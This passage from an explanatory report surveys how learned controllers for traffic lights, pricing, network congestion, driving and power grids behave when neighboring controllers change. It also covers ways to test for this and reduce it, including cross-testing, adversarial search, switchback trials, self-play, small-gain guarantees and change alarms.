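It is unclear how much of that gap comes from simultaneous learning, because the agents also had delayed rewards, little information about the rest of the network, and a short training period. In a separate experiment, Tayeen and colleagues trained one router alone and then together with a second router further along the path. The first router's reward was lower and fluctuated more when both learned. But the second router already used the best next hop when only the first was learning, and it was still trying bad ones when both were. Some of the loss may therefore come from the second router's poor choices early in training.

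The results for traffic lights were more encouraging. In *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020) simulated a four-by-four grid of intersections. Each of the 16 lights learned separately to reduce waiting at its own intersection, although its choices determined when cars reached the next one. After about 10,000 time steps, total waiting time was around 500 seconds, compared with about 2,200 for lights on a fixed 35-second schedule.

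Every 20,000 steps, the researchers switched the traffic between equal flows in both directions and a flow three times as heavy from west to east as from north to south. This change was unrelated to the lights' policies, and it did much more damage than the other learners did. When the lights stopped learning at the first change, waiting times rose rapidly. Lights that kept learning recovered. When a familiar pattern returned, those that measured only queues had to relearn it, while those that also measured approaching cars had no further trouble.

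Alegre and colleagues concluded that the other learners seemed to be "a minor obstacle". But they didn't train a single light among fixed ones for comparison, so they didn't measure the other learners' effect. They expect a clearer effect in more complex networks. Their conclusion also contrasts with the poor results of simultaneous learning in Suau and colleagues' larger traffic-light experiment.

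### Pricing without competitors

Sellers who set prices automatically often predict sales with a model that includes their own price but has no term for competitors. The usual defense is that the data already include the effects of competition. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) analyzes two competing sellers who both use such models and keep re-estimating them. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate, prices can settle at the Nash equilibrium (where neither seller gains by changing its price alone), at the price the two would choose if they cooperated, or at many other points that depend on where they started.

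An example with invented numbers shows how one market can produce all three. Each seller has no costs and sells 12 − 2p + q units, where p is its own price and q is its competitor's.

If q has varied independently of p in the data, a seller correctly estimates that raising its price by 1 loses 2 sales. Both prices then settle at 4, the Nash equilibrium, and each seller earns 32.

If the two prices have happened to rise and fall together, raising the price by 1 appears to lose only 1 sale, because the competitor's increase sends some customers back. Each seller then fits the line 12 − p, charges the cooperative price of 6, and earns 36. Either could earn 40.5 by cutting its price to 4.5 while the other stays at 6, but its model predicts that the cut would reduce its revenue to 33.75.

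Prices can also get stuck in between. If both sellers charge 5, each sells 7 units. The demand line 14 − 1.4p passes through that point, and 5 is the best price if demand follows that line. Once the prices stop moving, the data contain only that one point, so nothing contradicts the line.

Ignoring the competitor doesn't always hurt the seller. Cooper and colleagues show that sellers who do so can be better off than at the Nash equilibrium, presumably at their customers' expense. But *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (2018) cites several other studies in which ignoring competition had harmful effects.

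Outcomes also vary between runs in larger simulations. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) ran learning algorithms for 24 players in a detailed model of the cereal market. After 500,000 steps, half of the runs ended with a high value of the index that compares prices with a competitive reference, and the other half ended with much lower values. A developer who trained a pricing program against the result of one run could easily have picked an unrepresentative run.

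### Fast and slow adaptation

Some controllers keep learning after deployment rather than only during retraining. Lippi simulated one for a joint like an exoskeleton's, which becomes harder to control the further it bends. An ordinary controller first moved the joint gently while a small neural network learned to correct the controller's errors. The network then had to help with much larger movements.

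With its weights frozen, the network made the joint diverge in 64 of 100 runs. The table gives the average squared tracking error in the other 36.

| Controller | Tracking error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller alone | 0.204 |
| With a frozen network | 0.122 |
| With a network that learned at a well-chosen speed | 0.0044 |
| With a network that learned too slowly | 0.710 |
| With a network that learned too fast, with no cap on its steps | 19.3 |

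The fast learner reacted to brief disturbances and made the joint chatter. The slow one did worse on average than no network, probably because of a few very bad runs, since its results varied widely. The experiment has no neighbors, and the divergence came partly from the task changing from small movements to large ones, not only from the network's own actions.

Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, prove conditions under which such learning converges. They treat the controller and the distribution of its data as one system in which each changes the other. Near an equilibrium, both converge for any sufficiently small learning rate, provided that the learning update, including the effect of the shift in the data, still pushes the controller back toward the equilibrium. Convergence time is inversely proportional to the learning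 rate. The proof assumes that the physical system settles under every fixed controller and that each update averages over the whole distribution instead of a few samples.

In the worked example, moving x only part of the way to its newly trained value is equivalent to using a smaller learning rate. With e = −2.4, moving halfway gives x values of 0, 0.25, 0.225, 0.2275, and the swings disappear almost immediately. With e = 3, each update still moves x away from the resting point, so smaller steps only slow the runaway, as lower gains did with the strongest coupling in the two-loop example.

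Retraining less often does not have the same effect as retraining in small steps. If the developers wait a year for the neighbors to settle and then deploy the full best response, the sequence for e = −2.4 is still 0, 0.5, −0.1, 0.62, with a year between successive values.

In this case, both sides adapt at the same time, each responding to what the other did in the previous round. The table shows the result for e = −2.4 when each side moves a given fraction of the way to its target per round.

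| Controller's step | Neighbors' step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Swings grow by about 10% per round |
| 50% | 50% | Swings shrink by about 26% per round |
| 10% | 100% | Error shrinks by about 26% per round, without swings |
| 100% | 10% | Error shrinks by about 26% per round, without swings |

When the controller and its neighbors both take full steps, each aims at a position the other has just left, and they move in ever wider circles. If they adapt at similar speeds, they settle here only if both take smaller steps, and even then they circle first. If one side is ten times slower, the faster one nearly catches up before the slower one moves again. Convergence doesn't depend on which side is slower.

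How quickly each side adapts can matter a great deal for where they end up, however. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied a decision-maker, such as an online platform, and the people who adapt to it in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*. The faster side can find its best response between the slower side's updates, so the slower side can choose with that response in mind, which makes it the leader.

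Retraining very quickly thus gives the neighbors a chance to lead. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who sometimes log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on. Following isn't always a disadvantage, though. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in one standard classification problem, both the platform and the people it classifies prefer the outcome in which the people lead.

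A slow controller can lead, but only if its developers judge each policy by its results after the neighbors have responded. With e = 0.5, slow retraining that treats z as fixed still ends at 2/3. Suppose the developers instead deploy x = 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in turn and wait each time for the neighbors to settle. The losses are 0.85, 0.8125, 0.80 and 0.8125, so 0.4 is the best of the four. Each trial is a real deployment, and the comparison is valid only if the neighbors don't change for unrelated reasons between trials.

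## How can reliance on fixed neighbors be found and reduced, and at what cost?

Before releasing a policy, developers can learn a good deal about its dependence on its training neighbors by changing the neighbor and keeping everything else the same.

| Test | Change it detects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-test matrix | Replacement by another known controller | One training run per row |
| Sweep of the neighbor's gain and delay | Retuning | Many short runs |
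| Removal in the middle of a run | Shutdown, failure or saturation | Almost nothing |
| Neighbor that learns during the test | Adaptation to the policy | A full training run for the neighbor |
| Automated search | Damaging conditions that nobody thought of | Hours for each pair of controllers |

### Changing the neighbor before deployment

A *cross-test matrix* lists training neighbors in rows and test neighbors in columns. The Waymax experiment used a small matrix, with replay and IDM traffic in both the rows and the columns. Comparisons within a column are safest because every policy faces the same test. Scores within a row are harder to compare, because a worse score may only mean that those test neighbors are harder to deal with, as replayed cars are.

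The matrix can only reveal problems with the neighbors in its columns. The handover robot did well with partners from another training run because they started immediately, as its own partner did. At least one column should therefore hold a controller that somebody else built. Developers also have to keep that controller out of training, since a neighbor added to fix a bad score no longer tests anything new.

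To detect sensitivity to retuning, developers can sweep the neighbor's gain. Here is the result for the two-loop example with c = 0.8 and a learned controller that uses k1 = 1:

| Neighbor's gain k2 | Steps until an error falls below 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 |
| 1.0 | 21 |
| 1.1 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 255 |
| 1.3 | Never |

A single test at k2 = 1.0 would have landed on the best setting in the table. In the sweep, settling time nearly doubles between 1.0 and 1.1, which is a warning sign that appears before any instability. If the neighbor works from measurements one step old, the pair needs about 48 steps to settle at k2 = 1.0 instead of 21. Developers who have only a black-box model of the neighbor can still run a rough sweep in simulation by amplifying its corrections or delaying them by a few steps.

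The removal test switches the neighbor off partway through a run and later switches it on again. The controller that learned a gain of 2.78 beside a perfect neighbor would fail this test within five steps, although it would pass any test in which the neighbor works. For a policy with memory, starting the run without the neighbor is not enough, because the order of events can affect how the policy behaves. For example, Orca's share of a link depended on whether it or Cubic started first.

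To test a policy against a learning neighbor, developers freeze the policy and train a new neighbor against it, as Dewey and colleagues did with Solly. Training the neighbor on its own realistic reward shows what ordinary adaptation might do. Developers can instead reward it for hurting the policy to search for the worst case. A neighbor that finds no weakness in a day of training might find one in a week, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

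### Searching for damaging conditions

All these tests depend on someone choosing what to vary. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice for congestion controllers. It generates sets of network conditions, runs real sending software in them, and keeps those that most reduce the software's performance. Each set has one buffer size for the whole run and a series of intervals lasting 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, each with its own bandwidth and latency. A genetic algorithm recombines and randomly alters the most damaging sets to produce new ones.

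A program that only tried to minimize throughput would soon discover the disconnected cable. AdvNet therefore compares the target with a reference, which can be another controller in the same conditions:

score = (reference's result − target's result) / (larger of the two results)

If the reference gets 50 megabits per second and the target gets 10, the score is 0.8. On a dead link both get zero, so there is no gap.

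Real software gives slightly different results each time it runs, so the highest score among hundreds of trials is often partly luck. AdvNet therefore spends the last tenth of its time rerunning the 25 best candidates and discarding the weaker ones. Developers who search for bad neighbors by other methods should also rerun their worst cases.

Ahmed and colleagues tested every pairing of 17 algorithms in the Linux kernel, under two weightings of throughput and delay. The search ran for two hours per test, or 1,088 hours in total, and found damaging conditions in 448 of 544 cases. In a separate comparison with a one-hour budget, the search's genetic algorithm beat purely random conditions by 23 percent on average.

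AdvNet varies the link, not the neighbor's rule, and the kernel algorithms have hand-written rules. But one of AdvNet's modes is close to a retuning test. It measures how a competing sender performs alongside the old and new versions of a controller, and searches for conditions in which the update hurts the competitor most. The makers of a learned controller could use their own program as the competitor.

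The search found conditions in which Cubic got 12 times the throughput of BBR's first version. When the third version replaced the first, BBR got 11.6 times the throughput of Cubic. In the more ordinary tests described earlier, the third version appeared gentler than the first. Ahmed and colleagues trace the reversal to faults that both versions show in unusual conditions. Such a search proves that a failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it will.

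### Why a small trial can mislead

After the laboratory tests, companies usually run an A/B test, in which they give new software to a small share of users and compare them with the rest. This assumes that the two groups don't affect each other, which is false when they share a link, a road or a market.

Suppose ten applications share a 10-gigabit-per-second link, each using one connection and getting 1 gigabit per second. If one application opens a second connection, the link divides its capacity among eleven connections. That application now gets 1.82 gigabits per second and each of the others gets 0.91, so the improvement measured in the trial is 100 percent. If all ten open a second connection, each gets 1 gigabit per second again.

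*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) reproduced this in a lab. Applications with two connections got twice the throughput of those with one at every trial size, but giving every application two connections did not increase throughput and raised the share of data retransmitted by 200 percent. In tests of two widely used congestion controllers, the new one appeared to deliver 150 percent more throughput when few senders used it and 75 percent less when most did. The two delivered equal throughput when all senders used the same one.

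A trial can also make a good change look bad. Senders that spaced their packets evenly got 50 percent less throughput than their neighbors in every trial. When all senders did so, throughput didn't drop and retransmissions fell sharply.

Spang and colleagues then found the same problem at Netflix, which had capped its video quality in 2020 to relieve networks during the pandemic. They used two very similar 100-gigabit links that filled up every evening. For five days, they capped 95 percent of the traffic on one link and 5 percent on the other, covering about 14 million viewing sessions. When they compared capped with uncapped sessions on the same link, as an A/B test does, the cap appeared to lower throughput by 5 percent. When they compared the mostly capped link with the mostly uncapped one, throughput was 12 percent higher on the mostly capped link. The A/B comparison hid this gain because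 the cap also helped the control group, raising throughput for uncapped viewers on the mostly capped link by 16 percent.

A small trial and a full deployment correspond to different cells of the cross-test matrix, because nearly all of a learned controller's neighbors run the old software during the trial, while many are copies of itself after full deployment. A policy trained by self-play could therefore perform poorly in the trial and well afterwards. A policy like Aurora, which crowds out both Cubic and its own copies, could do the opposite.

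Netflix has thousands of such links, but only these two were suitable for a paired experiment. A more practical design is the *switchback*, which moves 90 to 99 percent of one network's traffic to the new software on randomly chosen days and back to the old software on the others. When Spang and colleagues reconstructed a switchback from their data, its estimates were close to those from the paired links. A simple before-and-after comparison gave wrong estimates for some measures, including throughput, probably because weekends differ from weekdays.

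This approach is less safe because nearly everyone on the chosen network gets unproven software. Each day also counts as roughly one data point, so a precise answer takes many days. One-day intervals are too short to detect adaptation that takes neighbors weeks.

### Self-play in driving

Changing the training neighbors can reduce the dependence these tests reveal. Mixing reactive cars with replayed ones, or correcting recordings as CausalSim does, can restore some missing reactions, but the neighbors still follow fixed rules. In self-play, the neighbors' behavior changes throughout training.

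Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, tried this at very large scale with a simulator called Gigaflow. Each simulated world holds up to 150 road users, all controlled by the same neural network. The simulator randomizes each road user's size, goal and reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the neighbors, so it has to cope with drivers whose intentions it can't observe.

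A full run covered 1.6 billion kilometers in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated rate of under $5 per million kilometers, the run cost less than $8,000, which is cheap for a driving policy. Building a simulator that fast is the expensive part.

The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without any human driving data. In Waymax, with IDM cars as neighbors, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers examined every collision and attributed 55.6 percent to unavoidable behavior by the IDM cars and 41.7 percent to scenes that began with a collision already under way. That left five that the policy caused and could have avoided. These attributions are the researchers' own, but even the raw collision rate of 0.4 percent is far below the rates of about 5 and 6.5 percent in the original Waymax experiment.

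The paper reports that the policy drove more than 3 million kilometers between incidents, but its neighbors in that test were copies of itself, with reward weights set to prioritize safety. This is the most favorable cell in a cross-test matrix, so the result is little evidence of how the policy would drive among other kinds of drivers.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. In the Waymax simulator, the networks collided in 4.32 and 2.20 percent of scenes, compared with 0.43 percent for Gigaflow. On the main test routes of the CARLA simulator, the better network left the road about as often as Gigaflow (0.72 against 0.64 on the benchmark's scale), but the other did so far more often (3.28).

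The team inspected 56 of the Waymax failures:

| What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle appeared in front of or inside the car | 20% |
| The car drove too close to the road edge and hit it | 18% |
| The rear of the car hit the road edge as it turned away | 14% |
| The car hit a vehicle that braked ahead or came from the side | 14% |
| The car left too little room while passing | 13% |
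| The car entered another vehicle's lane, and that vehicle hit it | 11% |
| Other | 10% |

About a third of the failures were plain driving errors at the road edge. Roughly a quarter involved a moving neighbor that didn't do what the policy needed. Sisask and colleagues list overreliance on other vehicles' cooperation as one reason for the gap to Gigaflow. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was coming toward it. Both cars braked, and then neither moved to clear the road.

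Another of their tests shows how self-play can hide a problem. They set up 63 encounters in which one copy of the policy approached from a main road and another from a side road with a stop line. No collisions occurred, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the encounters, and hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. The copies had learned their own convention for who goes first, which works among copies but could be dangerous with a human driver who expects the side-road car to wait.

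Self-play may not be to blame for these failures. The networks were small, and they trained on 630 and 57 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. The reward also had no penalty for failing to yield, which partly explains the stop-line result.

### Adding a little human data

*SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behavior one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for straying too far from an anchor, which is a reference model of human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much data the anchor needs. They trained a network to copy a small sample of human driving, then penalized the policy during self-play when its action probabilities differed from the network's. They ran all tests on new scenes.

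| Human data | Collisions with copies | Collisions with replayed humans | At-fault collisions with replayed humans | Off-road with replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and the whole training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. But the policy left the road more often, and ten minutes of data increased total collisions. The human neighbors in the test were also recordings, so the test doesn't show how these policies would negotiate with people who react.

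An anchor brings back a static element. *TerraZero* points out that it ties the policy to the logged behavior, and that some versions require a separate reference model throughout training. An anchor seems worthwhile when the neighbors are people, whose habits change slowly, but it is less attractive when they are another company's software, which can change overnight. Astraea's trouble with Cubic shows that self-play carries a similar risk in congestion control.

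### Many partners and a memory

Developers can deliberately assemble a varied set of partners instead of relying on self-play for variety, and give the policy memory to tell them apart. In most such methods, each partner sticks to one fixed behavior. The policy then learns to follow whatever its partner does, even when the partner would have gone along with something better.

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains a policy with two kinds of partner. Some follow a single convention, such as always meeting at the same landmark. Others can adapt, but only to some conventions. The policy isn't told which kind it is paired with. It learns to try the most valuable convention first and to switch to the partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow.

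According to the researchers' summary, when some conventions were worth more than others, ConventionPlay raised scores by 10 to 50 percent with adaptable partners and lowered them by 0 to 5 percent with rigid ones. The loss comes from probing. With a partner fixed on the worst convention, the policy took three to six steps to switch to it, while most other methods took one to three. In some settings the loss was larger than the summary suggests. For example, in a simulated manufacturing task with rigid partners, the better version of ConventionPlay scored 74.3 and the best competing method scored 81.3.

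Sriraman and colleagues also varied how many steps they let partners adapt before freezing them. ConventionPlay was slightly behind with partners that froze early, but it gained an advantage that grew the longer partners could adapt.

All three test tasks were cooperative two-player games with few conventions, and each adaptable partner needed its own training run. A probe in such a game loses a few points. On a highway, probing means edging toward a car that may not yield, so the policy would have to learn to do it with plenty of room to retreat.

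A bigger worry is exploitation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one agent learned to extort another that was adaptive. Weis and colleagues then trained two such extorting agents against each other, and both became more cooperative. When they combined the steps by having agents play half their games against random fixed strategies and half against another learning agent, cooperation emerged reliably.

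Both halves were necessary. Agents that trained only with another learner ended up betraying each other. So did agents that were told who their opponent was, because they no longer needed to work it out from its behavior. If real neighbors are likely to learn, a simulator's partner pool should therefore include some learners. However, the evidence comes from one game with two actions and 100 rounds, which is far simpler than a market or a road.

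### Designs with guaranteed margins

No set of training partners can include every neighbor that a controller might meet. Control theory instead offers a condition on the controller that, if met, keeps the system stable with every neighbor in some class.

The best-known condition is the *small-gain* condition. A component's gain here is the most it can amplify a signal over a whole run. If two components feed each other and the product of their gains is below 1, a disturbance shrinks each time it goes around the loop. For example, if the learned controller's side has a gain of at most 0.8, the system is stable with any neighbor whose gain stays below 1.25, even if that neighbor is retuned, replaced or still learning.

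A *passivity* condition limits energy instead. A passive component, such as a spring or a shock absorber, never gives back more energy than it has received. Two passive components in a loop can pass energy back and forth but can't create any, so oscillations can't grow. Passivity allows strong corrections but requires precise timing, because a late correction can push when it should pull. *Dissipativity-Based Data-Driven Decentralized Control of Interconnected Systems* (2025) uses a generalization of this idea to design local controllers that keep a whole network stable without central coordination, though only for linear systems. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) uses small-gain reasoning to combine guarantees for nonlinear subsystems, and the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of subsystems.

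In the two-loop example with c = 0.8, the tradeoff for such protection is a limit on k1. The builder chooses a range of neighbor gains that the pair must tolerate, and the stability condition then sets that limit.

| Neighbor gains to tolerate | Largest safe k1 | Steps to bring an error below 1 percent next to a constant neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 | 1.02 | 2 |
| Up to 1.5 | 0.68 | 5 |
| Up to 1.8 | 0.29 | 14 |

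The system pays for the wider range every day, including all the days on which the neighbor doesn't change. (The table assumes that the neighbor's gain stays constant during a run. A true small-gain condition also covers neighbors that change in the middle of one, and is usually stricter.)

Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks*, apply the idea to learned controllers in networks where units come and go. Ordinary controllers already keep the network stable, and a neural network adds corrections to improve performance. They build the neural network so that its gain can't exceed a chosen limit whatever its weights are, which means that training can search freely without ever breaking the limit. The whole system is stable if

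γ_Δ (γ_F + 1) γ_R < 1,

where γ_R is the gain of the neural layer, γ_F the gain of the existing network, and γ_Δ the size of the error in the controller's model of that network.

With invented values of γ_F = 4 and γ_Δ = 0.1, the neural layer's gain γ_R can be anything below 2. If a neighbor's owner retunes it and the model error γ_Δ doubles to 0.2, the limit falls to 1. A layer trained with a gain of 1.8 might still work, but the guarantee no longer holds. Saccani and colleagues describe the choice of γ_R as a trade-off between robustness and flexibility, since a smaller gain tolerates larger model errors but rules out stronger corrections.

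When a unit joins or leaves, one version of the method requires new gain settings only for units whose connections have changed. The other version needs information about the whole network but can allow stronger controllers. In an example with two units, it permits local gains of 0.46 instead of about 0.37 and 0.38. In a simulated direct-current microgrid, the neural layer smoothed voltage swings as the network and its loads changed.

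The guarantee depends on the ordinary controllers keeping the network stable after every permitted change, so someone has to check that this will hold before letting a new unit in. Nobody does this on the Internet or a public road, and nobody can promise that a stranger's controller has a gain below 1.25. Stability also rules out growing oscillations but doesn't prevent a neighbor from taking most of the bandwidth. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) still calls formal guarantees of stability and safety in large interconnected systems an open problem.

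### Noticing a change and falling back

However it was trained, a deployed controller should be able to detect that its neighbors have changed. In the earlier example, an observer that had seen a car yield 100 times needed at least three refusals to revise its belief. A standard alarm, the *cumulative sum*, avoids this problem by not building up credit for good behavior.

Suppose again that a neighbor normally yields 99.5 percent of the time, and the developers want to detect a drop to 90 percent. The alarm's score starts at zero. Each refusal adds 3.0, the logarithm of 0.10/0.005, and each yield subtracts 0.1, but the score never falls below zero. The alarm goes off when the score passes 5, which happens if a second refusal comes within ten encounters of the first.

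With these settings, the alarm goes off about 24 encounters after the change, on average. Those encounters include an average of 2.4 refusals, which lose 24 points at 10 points each. False alarms occur about once in 4,000 encounters. With a lower threshold, a single refusal would set off the alarm, but false alarms would occur about once in 200 encounters.

Two cars will rarely meet 24 times, but a company's fleet might meet another company's cars that often within minutes. The fleet would have to pool its records and recognize whose cars it had met. The alarm also can't identify why refusals have increased. The cause could be new software in the other cars, a holiday weekend, or a recent update to the fleet's own policy that makes it cut in more aggressively.

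After the alarm, the controller can switch to a more cautious rule. In the two-loop example, the neighbor's move from k2 = 1.0 to 1.3 makes errors double about every ten steps. If the learned controller takes 20 steps to detect the change and then lowers k1 from 1 to 0.5, the error has grown about fourfold, but the pair is stable again and removes 99 percent of it in roughly 31 steps. Engineers used a similar fix for Virginia's flickering lights, ending the oscillation by switching one solar plant to another control mode. In Saccani and colleagues' design, the operator could turn off the neural layer, since the ordinary controllers are stable without it.

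The controller shouldn't switch back to its old policy as soon as the system looks calm, because the cautious rule is producing that calm and the oscillation would return with k1 = 1. Before the switch, the developers have to test the old policy against the changed neighbor. Falling back to the cautious rule also changes the behavior that the other controllers respond to. A neighbor tuned to rely on the learned controller's strong corrections, like the controller with the gain of 2.78, could become unstable when those corrections weaken. The removal test should therefore include the controller's own fallback, with the neighbors still running.

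### Slower updates and advance notice

Retraining on the new behavior is the longer-term response, and its speed matters if the neighbors react in turn. In the retraining example with e = −2.4, moving halfway to each newly trained value stopped the growing swings. Partial steps are slower, however, when the neighbor has changed once and isn't reacting to the policy. A full step then fixes the policy in one release, while half steps need seven releases to remove 99 percent of the mismatch and steps of 10 percent need 44, or ten months of weekly updates. A reasonable compromise is to limit the size of routine updates but let the developers override the limit when they know a neighbor has been replaced.

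Operators can most easily learn that a neighbor has changed if its owner tells them. In the Texas case, engineers tried other remedies before learning that someone had changed the wind farm's settings. A message beforehand might have saved most of that work. Notice also helps with retraining, because operators can then distinguish changes the owner planned from changes the learned controller provoked. A date and a list of changed settings would be useful, but a sealed model of the new version would be better, since other operators could run their cross-tests before the change. Notice needn't reveal anyone's code, since the Australian engineers worked entirely with sealed models.

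Advance notice of changes works best where there are few owners and someone has the authority to require it, as on a power grid. A website operator can't warn every sender on the Internet. Traders who gave notice would reveal their plans, and competing sellers who told each other about upcoming changes to their pricing programs could violate competition law.

Railways use common entry requirements. Trains on an electrified line share one power supply, and their controllers can disturb it and each other. CEN-CENELEC (2025), the European standards organization, describes a new standard with precise requirements for accepting new trains or equipment, which covers problems such as electrical resonance and slow oscillations. A manufacturer can then design for a known class of neighbors without knowing each one. But according to a summary by the Estonian standards body EVS (2025), the standard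 doesn't apply to trains and power equipment already in service. A new train may share the line for decades with older neighbors that never had to meet the same requirements.
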